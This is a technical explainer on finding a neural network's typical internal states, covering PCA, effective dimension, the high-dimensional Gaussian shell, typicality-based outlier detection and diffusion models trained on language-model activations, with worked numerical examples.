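# Finding a neural network's typical internal states with dimensionality reduction

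## Activations, states and principal components

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Dimensionality reduction is a family of statistical methods that replace long lists of numbers with short ones while preserving as much as possible of the differences between the lists. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, use these methods to see which internal states a network usually occupies. One of the oldest is principal component analysis (PCA), which goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in the 1930s but became practical for sizable datasets only once computers were common, as Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) recount in their review *Principal component analysis*.

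### From inputs to a table of states

Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same, while the activations change with each input. All the activations at a chosen place in the network, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, which is the network's state at that place.

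In a language model, an activation's location is given by a layer and a token position. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model cuts text into, and a token's position is its place in the sequence. Nearly all language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each position and update it layer after layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model has learned for that token. It then passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both kinds of layer read from the stream and add their results to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier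 layers have added. After the last block, an unembedding step turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) shows how much data this produces. Ning and colleagues recorded activations at six points in each block, including two in the residual stream, one right after the attention layer adds its output and one right after the MLP does. One of their models, LLaMa-7B, has 32 blocks. They ran it on 64 passages from old books, each 2,048 tokens long. This gave 131,072 states at each recording point, each made up of 4,096 numbers. With one state per row, the table for each of the 192 recording points holds more than half a billion numbers.

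In general, the table has n rows, one per state, and d columns, one per coordinate. Taking a single state from each input, such as the one at the last token, gives one row per input, as does averaging the states over a whole passage. In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) instead made each token's residual stream a separate row. They gave six language models 200 short prompts for each of six word tasks, such as finding antonyms. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rows again had 4,096 entries.

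The reference set is the set of inputs used to produce the table. A table built from antonym prompts contains the model's states on those prompts, so it can only show which states are common for antonym prompts.

### Why anyone compresses the table

A table with thousands of columns is too large for a person to read. Elhage and colleagues put the width of the residual stream at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The reference page *DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives a width of 7,168 for that model, which was released in April 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026).

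Individual columns are hard to interpret. Early interpretability work tried to interpret single neurons, but as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, these turned out to respond to several unrelated kinds of features, so a high activation in one neuron has no single meaning. In the residual stream, the design also doesn't make any coordinate special. Elhage and colleagues (2021) pointed out that one could rotate the whole space, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. Training does leave certain coordinates with unusual statistics, according to findings cited by Guda (2026) in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, though this doesn't make those coordinates interpretable.

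Researchers want to know which states recur and which few directions account for most of the differences between states. A direction here is a weighted combination of columns. Ning and colleagues, for example, found that the outputs of the attention layers and the MLPs fall into clearly separate regions across the middle layers of their models. That pattern would be very hard to notice in the raw columns. PCA suits this search because it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. If all the states are rotated, the principal components rotate with them and the variance along each one stays the same.

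### PCA step by step

The states x₁ to xₙ are vectors of d numbers each. PCA first subtracts their mean, m, from every state, where m is the average of each coordinate across the n states. This centers the states on the origin without changing their positions relative to one another.

The next step is the covariance matrix, a d-by-d table that records how the columns vary together:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ

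The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are the variances of the individual columns. An off-diagonal entry is positive when two columns tend to be above their means together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, does the calculation in three lines of code and divides by n, as in the formula. Jolliffe and Cadima divide by n − 1. The choice rescales all the variances by the same factor and doesn't change the directions of the principal components.

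Then come the directions. If v is a direction of length one, the variance of the states along it is vᵀCv. Looking for the v that makes this as large as possible leads to the equation

Cv = λv

A nonzero vector v that satisfies Cv = λv is an eigenvector of C, and λ is its eigenvalue. The variance along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest variance, called the first principal component, or PC1. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance among all those at right angles to PC1, and so on. Each component's sign is arbitrary, because −v satisfies the equation whenever v does. Two programs can produce mirror-image plots from the same data, so "high on PC1" can't be interpreted without checking which states lie at each end.

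A state's score on a component is its coordinate along that direction after the mean has gone:

zᵢⱼ = vⱼ · (xᵢ − m)

With the scores in hand one can run the procedure backwards and rebuild an approximate state from the first k components:

x̂ᵢ = m + zᵢ₁v₁ + zᵢ₂v₂ + … + zᵢₖvₖ

With k = 30, thirty scores approximate a state's 4,096 activations, using a mean and a set of directions that all the states share. Jolliffe and Cadima show that no other flat k-dimensional summary has a smaller total squared error over the whole table. The average squared error per state is the sum of the eigenvalues left out.

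Most software skips the covariance matrix and instead applies a singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, to the centred table, which gives the same components. With either method, n centred states can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so a table of 100 states has at most 99 components with nonzero variance, however many columns it has.

### Explained variance and effective dimension

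The share of the total variance that lies along the first k components is their explained variance:

explained variance = (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / Σⱼ λⱼ

In Lee and Vijayan's tables, 30 components explained between 40% and 90% of the variance in states with about 5,000 dimensions, depending on the model and the task. These figures come from narrow reference sets of prompts that all share one format.

Explained variance needs a choice of k. The effective dimension gives a single number for the whole table. It is the participation ratio of the eigenvalues:

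effective dimension = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

The effective dimension is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and d if the variance spreads evenly over d directions. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. For example, adding a sixth eigenvalue of 0.01 to five eigenvalues of 1 raises a strict count from 5 to 6, but raises the effective dimension only from 5 to about 5.02.

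Guda uses this effective dimension to decide how many components to keep. In eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, it starts from the direction in the residual stream that corresponds to the token the model is about to predict. It removes that direction, runs PCA on what remains, keeps roughly as many components as the effective dimension indicates, and then repeats this once. On prompts that call for a one-word answer, the region formed by these directions had fewer than 20 effective dimensions in every model, out of thousands. The small number is partly built in, because the procedure keeps at most twelve components in the first round, but the measured values for that round stayed in single digits.

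The measure of effective dimension comes out too low when there are few states. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimator and derive an approximate rule for the error under simplifying assumptions. By that rule, a table with a true effective dimension of 50 and only 100 rows gives a value of about 33.

The participation ratio is also easily confused with the "effective rank" that some papers report. The effective rank is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread, and equals exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ), where pⱼ is the jth eigenvalue's share of the total. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) uses it. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio is never larger than this effective rank. The two are equal when all the non-zero eigenvalues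 are equal, and diverge when there is a long tail of small ones. Suppose one eigenvalue is 100 and a hundred others are 1 each. The participation ratio is about 4 and the effective rank is 20, while reaching 90% of the variance takes 81 components. All three numbers are correct, but calling the states "about four-dimensional" would badly mislead a reader who took it to mean that four numbers can reconstruct them.

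### A four-state example

For example, suppose a network has two units at the chosen place, and four inputs produce the states (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1).

Each column adds up to zero, so the mean is (0, 0) and subtracting it changes nothing. The squares in the first column are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which average 2.5, and the squares in the second column have the same average. The product of the two numbers in each row is 2, so the average product is also 2. The covariance matrix therefore has 2.5 on the diagonal and 2 off it.

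Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (4.5, 4.5), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4.5. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.5, −0.5), so the other eigenvalue is 0.5. PC1 points along (1, 1), the direction in which both units rise together, and explains 4.5 / (4.5 + 0.5) = 90% of the variance. The effective dimension is 5² / (4.5² + 0.5²), or about 1.22.

To get the scores, first scale both directions to length one by dividing them by √2.

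| State | Score on PC1 | Score on PC2 | Rebuilt from PC1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.12 | 0.71 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (1, 2) | 2.12 | −0.71 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (−1, −2) | −2.12 | 0.71 | (−1.5, −1.5) |
| (−2, −1) | −2.12 | −0.71 | (−1.5, −1.5) |

Each rebuilt state misses the original by 0.5 in each coordinate. The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is the eigenvalue of the component left out. The rebuilt table has only two distinct rows, because PC1 separates the first two states from the last two but does not distinguish (2, 1) from (1, 2). If the network's output depended on which of its two units was larger, the summary would lose that information despite keeping 90% of the variance.

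### The mean is not a state

All four states are √5, or about 2.24, from the mean. The network never entered the mean state, so the mean does not describe its normal condition. The nearest thing to a "usual" state is one of the two small groups of states on either side of the mean.

PCA does not reveal this, because it uses only the table's mean and covariance matrix, and very different tables can share both. Consider eight states: four at (0, 0), and one each at (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The mean is again (0, 0). The covariance matrix is exactly the same as before, and so are the components, the explained variance and the effective dimension. But now half of the states are exactly at the mean. A plot of the scores would show the difference, which is a good reason to look at the scores as well as the percentages.

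The components also don't depend on where the whole cloud is. Adding (10, −10) to each of the four original states leaves PC1 pointing along (1, 1) and explaining 90% of the variance. PCA describes how states differ from one another, but it can't determine whether a researcher should define a typical state as the average, the most common kind or something else.

Some researchers deliberately leave the mean in. Ning and colleagues do so to keep the origin in place in their plots. This changes what the leading component represents. For the shifted states (12, −9), (11, −8), (9, −12) and (8, −11), PCA without centring puts the first component along (1, −1), the direction from the origin to the mean, which accounts for 98% of the total sum of squares. The old PC1 becomes the second component. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports the same effect in real text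 embeddings, where the mean direction dominates the eigenvalues unless the mean is subtracted first. A claim that one direction accounts for nearly everything is therefore hard to judge without knowing whether the data were centred.

### Other directions, and changing the states

PCA is one of several ways to summarise the table. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP draw two-dimensional maps that try to keep neighbouring states close together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each state from a few of them. The SAE in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) turns each state of 2,560 numbers into 16,384 features, most of them zero. Unlike PCA, an SAE can have more directions than the table has columns, and they do not have to be at right angles to each other.

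All of these methods use only the recorded states, and a direction with a lot of variance may have little effect on the output. Guda found that the direction of the token a model is about to predict is almost at right angles to the components with the most variance. To find out what a direction does, researchers have to change the states while the network runs.

Ablation means removing a component from the states and measuring how the output changes. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applies it to a handful of residual-stream directions that seem critical for induction, the continuation of patterns from earlier in the text. The choice of directions needs care because deleting ones that carry a lot of content damages the model's predictions in general.

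Steering adds a chosen direction to a network's states to see how its behaviour changes. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a closely related technique that uses principal components to increase or decrease a model's tendency to agree with its user.

Lee and Vijayan tried something similar on their word tasks. They picked the three of thirty components along which the answer words were easiest to predict from the question words, and pushed the state at the last token along them. This changed the answers of three models from 2021 to 2023 in 96% to 100% of trials. Pushes of the same size along the three least predictable components changed 1% to 25% of answers. In the newer Gemma 3 27B, pushes along the most predictable components changed about 70% of answers on two tasks, but only 9% on the third, where pushes along the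 least predictable ones changed 6%.

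## What makes an internal state typical

To find a network's usual state, a researcher must first define "typical". Some definitions use a single point, which may be the mean of all the states, the point where states are densest, the recorded state closest to all the others, or the centre of a cluster. Others use a region, such as a normal range of scores along one direction or the area that contains nearly all the states. These definitions can give very different results on the same table of states.

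### The mean and the medoid

A program can compute the mean state in one pass through the table, and no other point has a smaller total squared distance to the states. The mean works well for comparing groups of inputs. For instance, many steering directions are the mean state on one kind of prompt minus the mean state on another.

But the earlier example with four states, (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), showed that a network may never enter its mean state. The mean is also sensitive to extreme values. Adding a fifth state at (100, 100) would move it from (0, 0) to (20, 20), which is far from all five states.

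The medoid is the recorded state with the smallest total distance to all the others. It always comes from an actual input, which a researcher can look up. Finding it requires measuring the distance between every pair of states. For a table of 131,072 states, the size of the LLaMa-7B tables described earlier, that is about 8.6 billion distances, so using a random subset is more practical.

In the four-state example every state is a medoid, because each has a total distance of 10.13 to the other three. Adding (100, 100) leaves only (2, 1) and (1, 2) as medoids, because they are slightly nearer to the new state. Unlike the mean, the medoid stays among the ordinary states, but it now represents only one of two equally large groups. The medoid is therefore misleading when the states form several groups, though it is a good way to find a representative example when they form one.

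### The densest point

To find where states are most concentrated, a researcher can use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped bump over each state and adds up the bumps. The highest point of the sum is where the states are densest. This is useful when a network often returns to nearly the same state. In the earlier eight-state example, where half the states were exactly at (0, 0), that point is both the densest and the most common state.

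The result depends on the width of the bumps, though. In the four-state example, bumps with a standard deviation below 0.71 give four peaks, one near each state. Widths between 0.71 and 2.12 give two peaks, one on each side of the mean. Above 2.12 there is a single peak at (0, 0), the state that never occurred. No width is correct in itself, so anyone who claims to have found the "most common" state should report the width they used.

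With thousands of columns, states are also so far apart that narrow bumps barely overlap and wide ones blur everything together. Even a perfect estimate of the density can point to a state the network never reaches, for reasons explained below.

### Cluster centres and k-means

When states form several groups, it makes sense to look for a typical state in each. The most common method is k-means:

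1. Choose the number of clusters, k, and pick k states as starting centres.
2. Assign every state to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the states assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no state changes cluster.

Each round lowers the total squared distance between the states and their centres or leaves it unchanged. Suppose k is 2 and the starting centres are (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Then (1, 2) joins the first cluster and (−1, −2) joins the second. The centres move to (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), every state stays in its cluster, and the procedure stops with a total squared distance of 2.

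Poorly chosen starting centres can lead to a bad result. If the starting centres are (2, 1) and (1, 2), then (−1, −2) is slightly closer to (2, 1) and (−2, −1) is slightly closer to (1, 2). The centres move to (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Again no state changes cluster, so the procedure stops, but each cluster now combines states from opposite sides and the total squared distance is 18. The usual remedy is to run k-means from many random starts and keep the run with the smallest total.

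We can't use that total to determine how many clusters there are, because its lowest possible value keeps falling as k grows and reaches zero when every state has its own cluster. K-means also doesn't test whether there are any clusters. With k set to 2, it will split a single round cloud in half and return two centres. Each centre is also a mean, so it has the mean's drawbacks. For example, the centre (1.5, 1.5) isn't a recorded state, so anyone who wants an example to read should take the cluster's medoid instead.

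### A normal range along one direction

When only one direction matters, a researcher can compute each reference state's score along it and call a new state normal if its score falls between, for example, the 5th and 95th percentiles. Researchers studying the default persona of chat models used the 25th percentile along one direction as the edge of the normal range.

The same idea helps to check whether an experiment has pushed a network into unnatural states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) altered the residual stream of the language model Gemma 3 and compared the change with the natural variation between states at the same position across 3,000 trials. It measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction, and the ratio of the states' lengths. For natural pairs, the 5th to 95th percentile range was 0.997 to 1.000 for the cosine and 0.90 to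 1.11 for the ratio. The altered states had length ratios between 0.91 and 1.10, which is inside the natural range. Their cosines were above 0.99, so some may have been below the natural range's lower limit of 0.997.

A state can pass this kind of check on several directions and still be a combination that never occurs. In the four-state example, both units range from −2 to 2, so (2, −2) is within the normal range for each. But the two units normally rise and fall together. On PC2, which measures the difference between them, (2, −2) scores 2.83, while the recorded states all score 0.71 or −0.71.

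Checking many directions creates the opposite problem, because nearly every ordinary state can look abnormal in at least one of them. If 50 scores are independent and each has a 90% chance of being within its range, only about one ordinary state in 200 will be within all 50 ranges.

### Why high-dimensional samples avoid their mean

The mean scores zero on every component, so it usually passes every check that looks at one direction at a time, but it can still be a very unusual state. The standard example is a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Suppose each of a state's 4,096 numbers is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The state's squared length is the sum of the squares of these numbers. Each square averages 1 and has a variance of 2, so the sum averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of √8,192, or about 90.5. The state's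 length is therefore about 64, give or take 0.7, whereas the mean state has length 0.

The samples form a thin shell around the mean, which has length 0. Fewer than one sample in 100 million would have a length below 60, so in practice none comes near the mean.

Yet the mean is the densest point. The density there is e²⁰⁴⁸ times the density at a distance of 64, a factor of about 10⁸⁸⁹. What keeps samples away is the lack of room. The volume of a thin shell of radius r is proportional to r⁴⁰⁹⁵, so the chance of landing at distance r is proportional to

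r⁴⁰⁹⁵ × e^(−r²/2)

which is largest at r = √4,095, or about 63.99. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on models that generate video, uses the same example to distinguish probability density from probability mass, which is density multiplied by volume.

Samples are also far from each other. *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (2026) notes that two independent samples are nearly at right angles. The distance between them is therefore about √(64² + 64²), or 90.5, so each sample is much closer to the mean than to any other sample. Even the medoid of a set of 1,000 samples would have an average distance to the others less than 2% below that of an ordinary sample.

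A two-component plot doesn't show a sample's full distance from the mean. A sample with scores of 0.1 and −0.2 on the two components appears almost at the mean, but the other 4,094 dimensions put it about 64 away. Around 12% of samples would land within half a unit of the centre of such a plot. A position in the middle of a PCA plot is therefore no evidence that a state is close to the mean. t-SNE maps are no more reliable for spotting unusual states, because t-SNE tends to place outliers close to other points.

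### How the shell depends on effective dimension

Activations don't vary equally in all directions, so 4,096 is usually the wrong number to use in this calculation. For a Gaussian whose PCA eigenvalues are λⱼ, the squared distance from the mean averages Σλⱼ and has a variance of 2Σλⱼ². Its standard deviation relative to its average is therefore

relative spread = √(2 Σλⱼ²) / Σλⱼ = √(2/D)

where D is the effective dimension. With D = 4,096, the squared distance varies by only 2.2%. With D = 50 it varies by 20%, and with D = 10 by 45%, at which point there is no thin shell to speak of. The distance itself varies about half as much as its square, so by about 10% when D is 50.

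However, states can stay far from the mean even when the effective dimension is low and their distances from the mean vary widely. The earlier example, with one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1, has an effective dimension of about 4 and a relative spread of 71%. But the hundred small components alone keep a Gaussian state about 10 units from the mean, and the root-mean-square distance is only 14.

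Real states also don't have to be Gaussian. In the four-state example, the effective dimension is 1.22, so the formula gives a spread of 128%, but all four states are exactly the same distance from the mean. Measuring the distances is therefore safer than inferring them from the formula.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, measured how far text embeddings lie from their mean. A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text. The embeddings of 10,000 harmless texts, each a vector of 1,024 numbers, formed a shell around the mean. Their distances from the mean closely matched the chi distribution, which the lengths of Gaussian samples follow. This match is weaker evidence that the embeddings are Gaussian than it looks, because with 1,024 dimensions the chi distribution is almost a bell curve, and distances in many other kinds of data would fit it too.

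They then tried to tell 2,000 toxic texts from the harmless ones by their distance from the harmless mean. Ordinary distance did this poorly. Mahalanobis distance, which divides each score by the standard deviation of its component, did much better:

M² = Σⱼ zⱼ² / λⱼ

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text looks more unusual than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ordinary distance scored 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.944. A small departure along a direction in which harmless texts hardly vary can be more revealing than a large one along PC1.

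Giving every component equal weight can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used Mahalanobis distance on the states of four image classifiers to detect unfamiliar images. They ran PCA on familiar and unfamiliar images together and kept whichever number of components, from 32 to 256, worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, so the discarded components had mostly been making detection worse. But choosing the number of components this way required having the unfamiliar images in advance. In one classifier, the components that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on two others.

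### The typical set and a test for it

Information theory offers a definition of typicality that covers the Gaussian shell and applies to other distributions as well. If p(x) is the density at x, then −log p(x) measures how surprising x is, and its average over the distribution is the entropy, H. A point belongs to the typical set if its surprise is close to that average:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

where ε is a small margin. For a Gaussian with mean m and the same variance σ² in all d dimensions, this simplifies to

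½ |d − ‖x − m‖²/σ²| ≤ ε

which describes a shell of radius σ√d. In the 4,096-dimensional example the mean misses the target by 2,048. It is too unsurprising to be typical.

Strictly, the definition applies to long sequences of independent draws, whose average surprise is almost always close to H. A single sample with thousands of independent coordinates behaves in much the same way. The coordinates of real data are rarely independent, which limits how far the idea extends.

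Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned the definition into a practical test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They wanted to explain a failure of generative models, which learn a density from examples. A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images, even though it never generated anything that looked like a house number. The researchers suspected that the house numbers, like the centre of the Gaussian, had high density but were not typical.

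Their test starts with a trained model and estimates H as the average surprise of the training images. It then draws many random batches from a held-out set of similar images and records how far each batch's average surprise is from H. The threshold is the 99th percentile of those gaps. The test labels a new batch as coming from a different source if its gap exceeds the threshold in either direction. A simple density cut-off would reject only images with too little density, so it would have accepted the house numbers.

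With batches of ten images, the test flagged all of the house-number batches and wrongly flagged about 1% of batches from the familiar source. With batches of two, it flagged 42% of the house-number batches. The test failed in some cases. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave almost the same range of densities to pictures of letters as to pictures of clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of the letter batches even when each contained 25 images.

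One weakness of the test is that it checks only one average. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an atypical vector that passes. Choose two numbers whose squares add up to 2, then repeat the pair until the vector is full. With 4,096 entries, its length is exactly 64, so it lies in the middle of the Gaussian shell, but a Gaussian sample would never repeat like that. *StressDream* therefore describes a typical sample by a collection of statistics that must all be near their expected values.

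Wang and colleagues also tested a version for single images, which labels an image as unusual if its density is far above or below the median. In distinguishing photographs from house numbers, this version had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.16 for a simple density cut-off and 0.83 for a test for leftover patterns between neighbouring pixels.

Later work has kept the idea and changed the measurement. *LACToS* (2026), which looks for anomalies in parts of images, still cites typicality as more effective than density for judging whole images. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) points out that the original test loses power when batches are small or the entropy estimate is poor. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, proposed a measure for single points that needs neither the density itself nor the entropy. It divides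 the squared slope of the log density at x by the log density's curvature there:

T(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖² / (−∇² log p(x))

The numerator and denominator of T(x) have the same average over the whole distribution. For the Gaussian, T(x) is ‖x − m‖²/(dσ²), which is 0 at the mean and about 1 on the shell. For other distributions the usual value can differ from 1, so Barkley and colleagues first record T on familiar data and then check whether a new point's value is common among those recorded. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies this kind of typicality score to the internal representations of pretrained networks.

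### Density depends on the coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes whenever a change of coordinates stretches or squeezes the space. If f is an invertible change of coordinates, the new density is

p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and |det J(x)| is the factor by which f expands volumes near x.

For example, suppose a single activation x is always positive and has density e^(−x), which is highest at x = 0. If we record log x instead, we lose no information, but the density now peaks at log x = 0, which corresponds to x = 1. The most common activation appears to have moved from 0 to 1, although the network is doing exactly the same thing. The median corresponds to x = 0.69 either way.

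In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) built a general objection on this. They argue that if two descriptions of an object contain the same information, the object should be an outlier under both or neither. Density-based definitions violate that principle, even when the true density is known perfectly. Under mild conditions, a change of coordinates can make any distribution uniform, with a density of 1 everywhere. Every point then has a surprise equal to the entropy, so every point passes the typicality test. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

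How much this matters for activations depends on what a researcher does to them. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the columns scales volume by the same factor everywhere, so the surprise of every state and the entropy change by the same amount and the typical set stays the same. Nonlinear steps can change the typical set. For example, dividing every state by its length, a common step before comparing directions, puts all the states at the same distance from the origin and erases any information in the lengths.

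The other definitions have their own sensitivities:

| Definition | Rotate all states | Rescale columns separately | Apply a nonlinear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Same state | Same state | Can change |
| Medoid | Same state | Can change | Can change |
| Densest point of the true density | Same state | Same state | Can change |
| k-means clusters | Same clusters | Can change | Can change |
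| Typical set | Same set | Same set | Can change |
| Percentile range of a given score | Same range | Same range | Same if the order of scores is kept |

Le Lan and Dinh suggest making the hidden choice explicit by replacing the density p(x) with the ratio p(x)/q(x), where q is the density of some background distribution. The volume factors cancel, so the ratio is the same in all coordinates. For example, a researcher might compare the density of states on medical questions with their density on general web text. But the researcher still has to choose the background, and a different choice will make different states stand out.

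### Typical of which inputs

All of these definitions depend on the reference set, so changing the mix of inputs can change which states count as typical even when the network stays the same. Suppose the inputs behind (2, 1) and (1, 2) appear three times each in the four-state table, and the other two appear once each. The mean moves from (0, 0) to (0.75, 0.75), and only (2, 1) and (1, 2) remain medoids.

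Barkley and colleagues show the same dependence with a simulated humanoid robot. They recorded one policy that had learned to stand and another that had learned to walk, with the same body and physics. When they fitted a diffusion model to the walking data, the values of T clustered near 1 for walking and were higher and more scattered for standing. When they fitted the model to the standing data instead, walking became the unusual behaviour.

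Typicality is relative to a reference set, which can be useful for detecting threats. Ganguly and colleagues built a reference set of about 40,000 harmless prompts so that a prompt far from the set could count as a possible threat. Their full system uses each prompt's nearest neighbours in three embedding spaces. It is trained without harmful examples, so nobody has to anticipate every kind of attack. The drawback is that a prompt can be unlike the reference set without being harmful, as when someone makes a harmless request on a strange topic.

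Conversely, an unfamiliar input can produce a typical state, so a typical state does not show that the input was typical. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The states for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because training had never required a feature that separates the two. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

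### A generative model of activations

In February 2026, in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues tried to learn the whole distribution of a language model's states instead of summarising it with a few points or directions. They ran Llama, an open-weight language model, on web text and collected one billion states from the residual stream at a middle layer, each from a single token. They then trained a separate diffusion model to generate similar states. They did this for versions of Llama with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

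A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data. In each training step, the program picks a real state x, a sample of Gaussian noise ε and a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

The diffusion model receives the mixture and t and predicts ε − x, the direction from the real state to the noise. The diffusion loss is the average squared error of this prediction. To generate a new state, the program starts with pure noise and takes many small steps against the predicted direction. Unlike PCA or an SAE, this procedure doesn't assume that states are sums of a few fixed directions. But it takes a lot of compute. The largest diffusion model for the 1-billion-parameter Llama had 3.3 billion parameters.

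Nobody can judge a generated state by looking at it, so Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated states with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance. If the two sets have means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, the distance is

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

A lower distance is better. The lowest distance to expect is the one between two sets of real states, which is above zero because the samples are finite. The researchers also measured states that an SAE reconstructs from real ones.

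| States compared with real ones | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Other real states (the floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Generated by the diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Rebuilt by an SAE | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The diffusion model did better in both cases, even though it started from noise and the SAE started from real states. For the larger Llama, its advantage was modest, and the generated states were still at more than twice the floor. Plots of the first two principal components would not have shown these differences, because both the generated states and the SAE's reconstructions looked about the same as real states on them.

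The Fréchet distance can also miss differences between states, because it uses only means and covariances. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) drew synthetic states from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real ones, which makes the Fréchet distance close to zero by design. When they passed both kinds of state through further layers of the language model, the real states generally grew longer, while at many layers the synthetic ones shrank. At the best layers, this difference alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, depending on the model. This fits other evidence that networks have stable regions around their natural states. It also means that a state can match every statistic PCA uses and still be one the network would not produce.

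A more demanding check is to put artificial states back into the language model. Luo and colleagues mixed real states half and half with noise, cleaned them up with the diffusion model, and substituted the results for the originals. This raised Llama's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for SAE reconstructions. The two methods discard different amounts of the original state, so the comparison doesn't measure realism alone, but Llama still worked almost normally with the cleaned-up states.

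The same clean-up works on steered states. Strong steering often makes a language model repeat itself or produce nonsense. Luo and colleagues added noise to the steered states and let the diffusion model remove it, which pulled the states back towards the usual distribution while keeping much of the intended change. For the same steering effect, the text became more fluent, and the benefit was greatest when the steering was strong. This is good evidence that some of the damage from steering comes from leaving the usual distribution rather than from the intended change.

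The diffusion model can generate any number of realistic states, but it doesn't sort them into kinds, name them or rank them from common to rare. Someone who wants to know what the usual states represent still has to cluster them, or read the inputs that produced similar ones. What counts as usual is also specific to web text, one layer and individual tokens. Luo and colleagues mention using the diffusion loss to flag unusual states, but only as future work.

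*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) tests that idea on a model trained on protein sequences. The diffusion loss was 0.869 for ordinary states and rose steadily with the strength of steering, to 1.743. One round of clean-up lowered it to 0.944. This drop is less informative than the rise, because the same diffusion model did both the clean-up and the scoring. When the researchers fed the finished protein sequences back into the protein model, those made with the clean-up were no closer to the usual distribution than those made without it.

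A low diffusion loss isn't proof of typicality either. For standard Gaussian states in d dimensions and a perfect diffusion model, the expected loss per coordinate at a given t is

(t²‖x‖²/d + (1 − t)²) / (t² + (1 − t)²)²

Averaged over all t, the loss is 1.57 for a state on the shell and 0.79 for the mean. The mean never occurs as a state, yet its loss is exactly half that of a typical state. As with density, a fair test has to flag values that are too low as well as too high.

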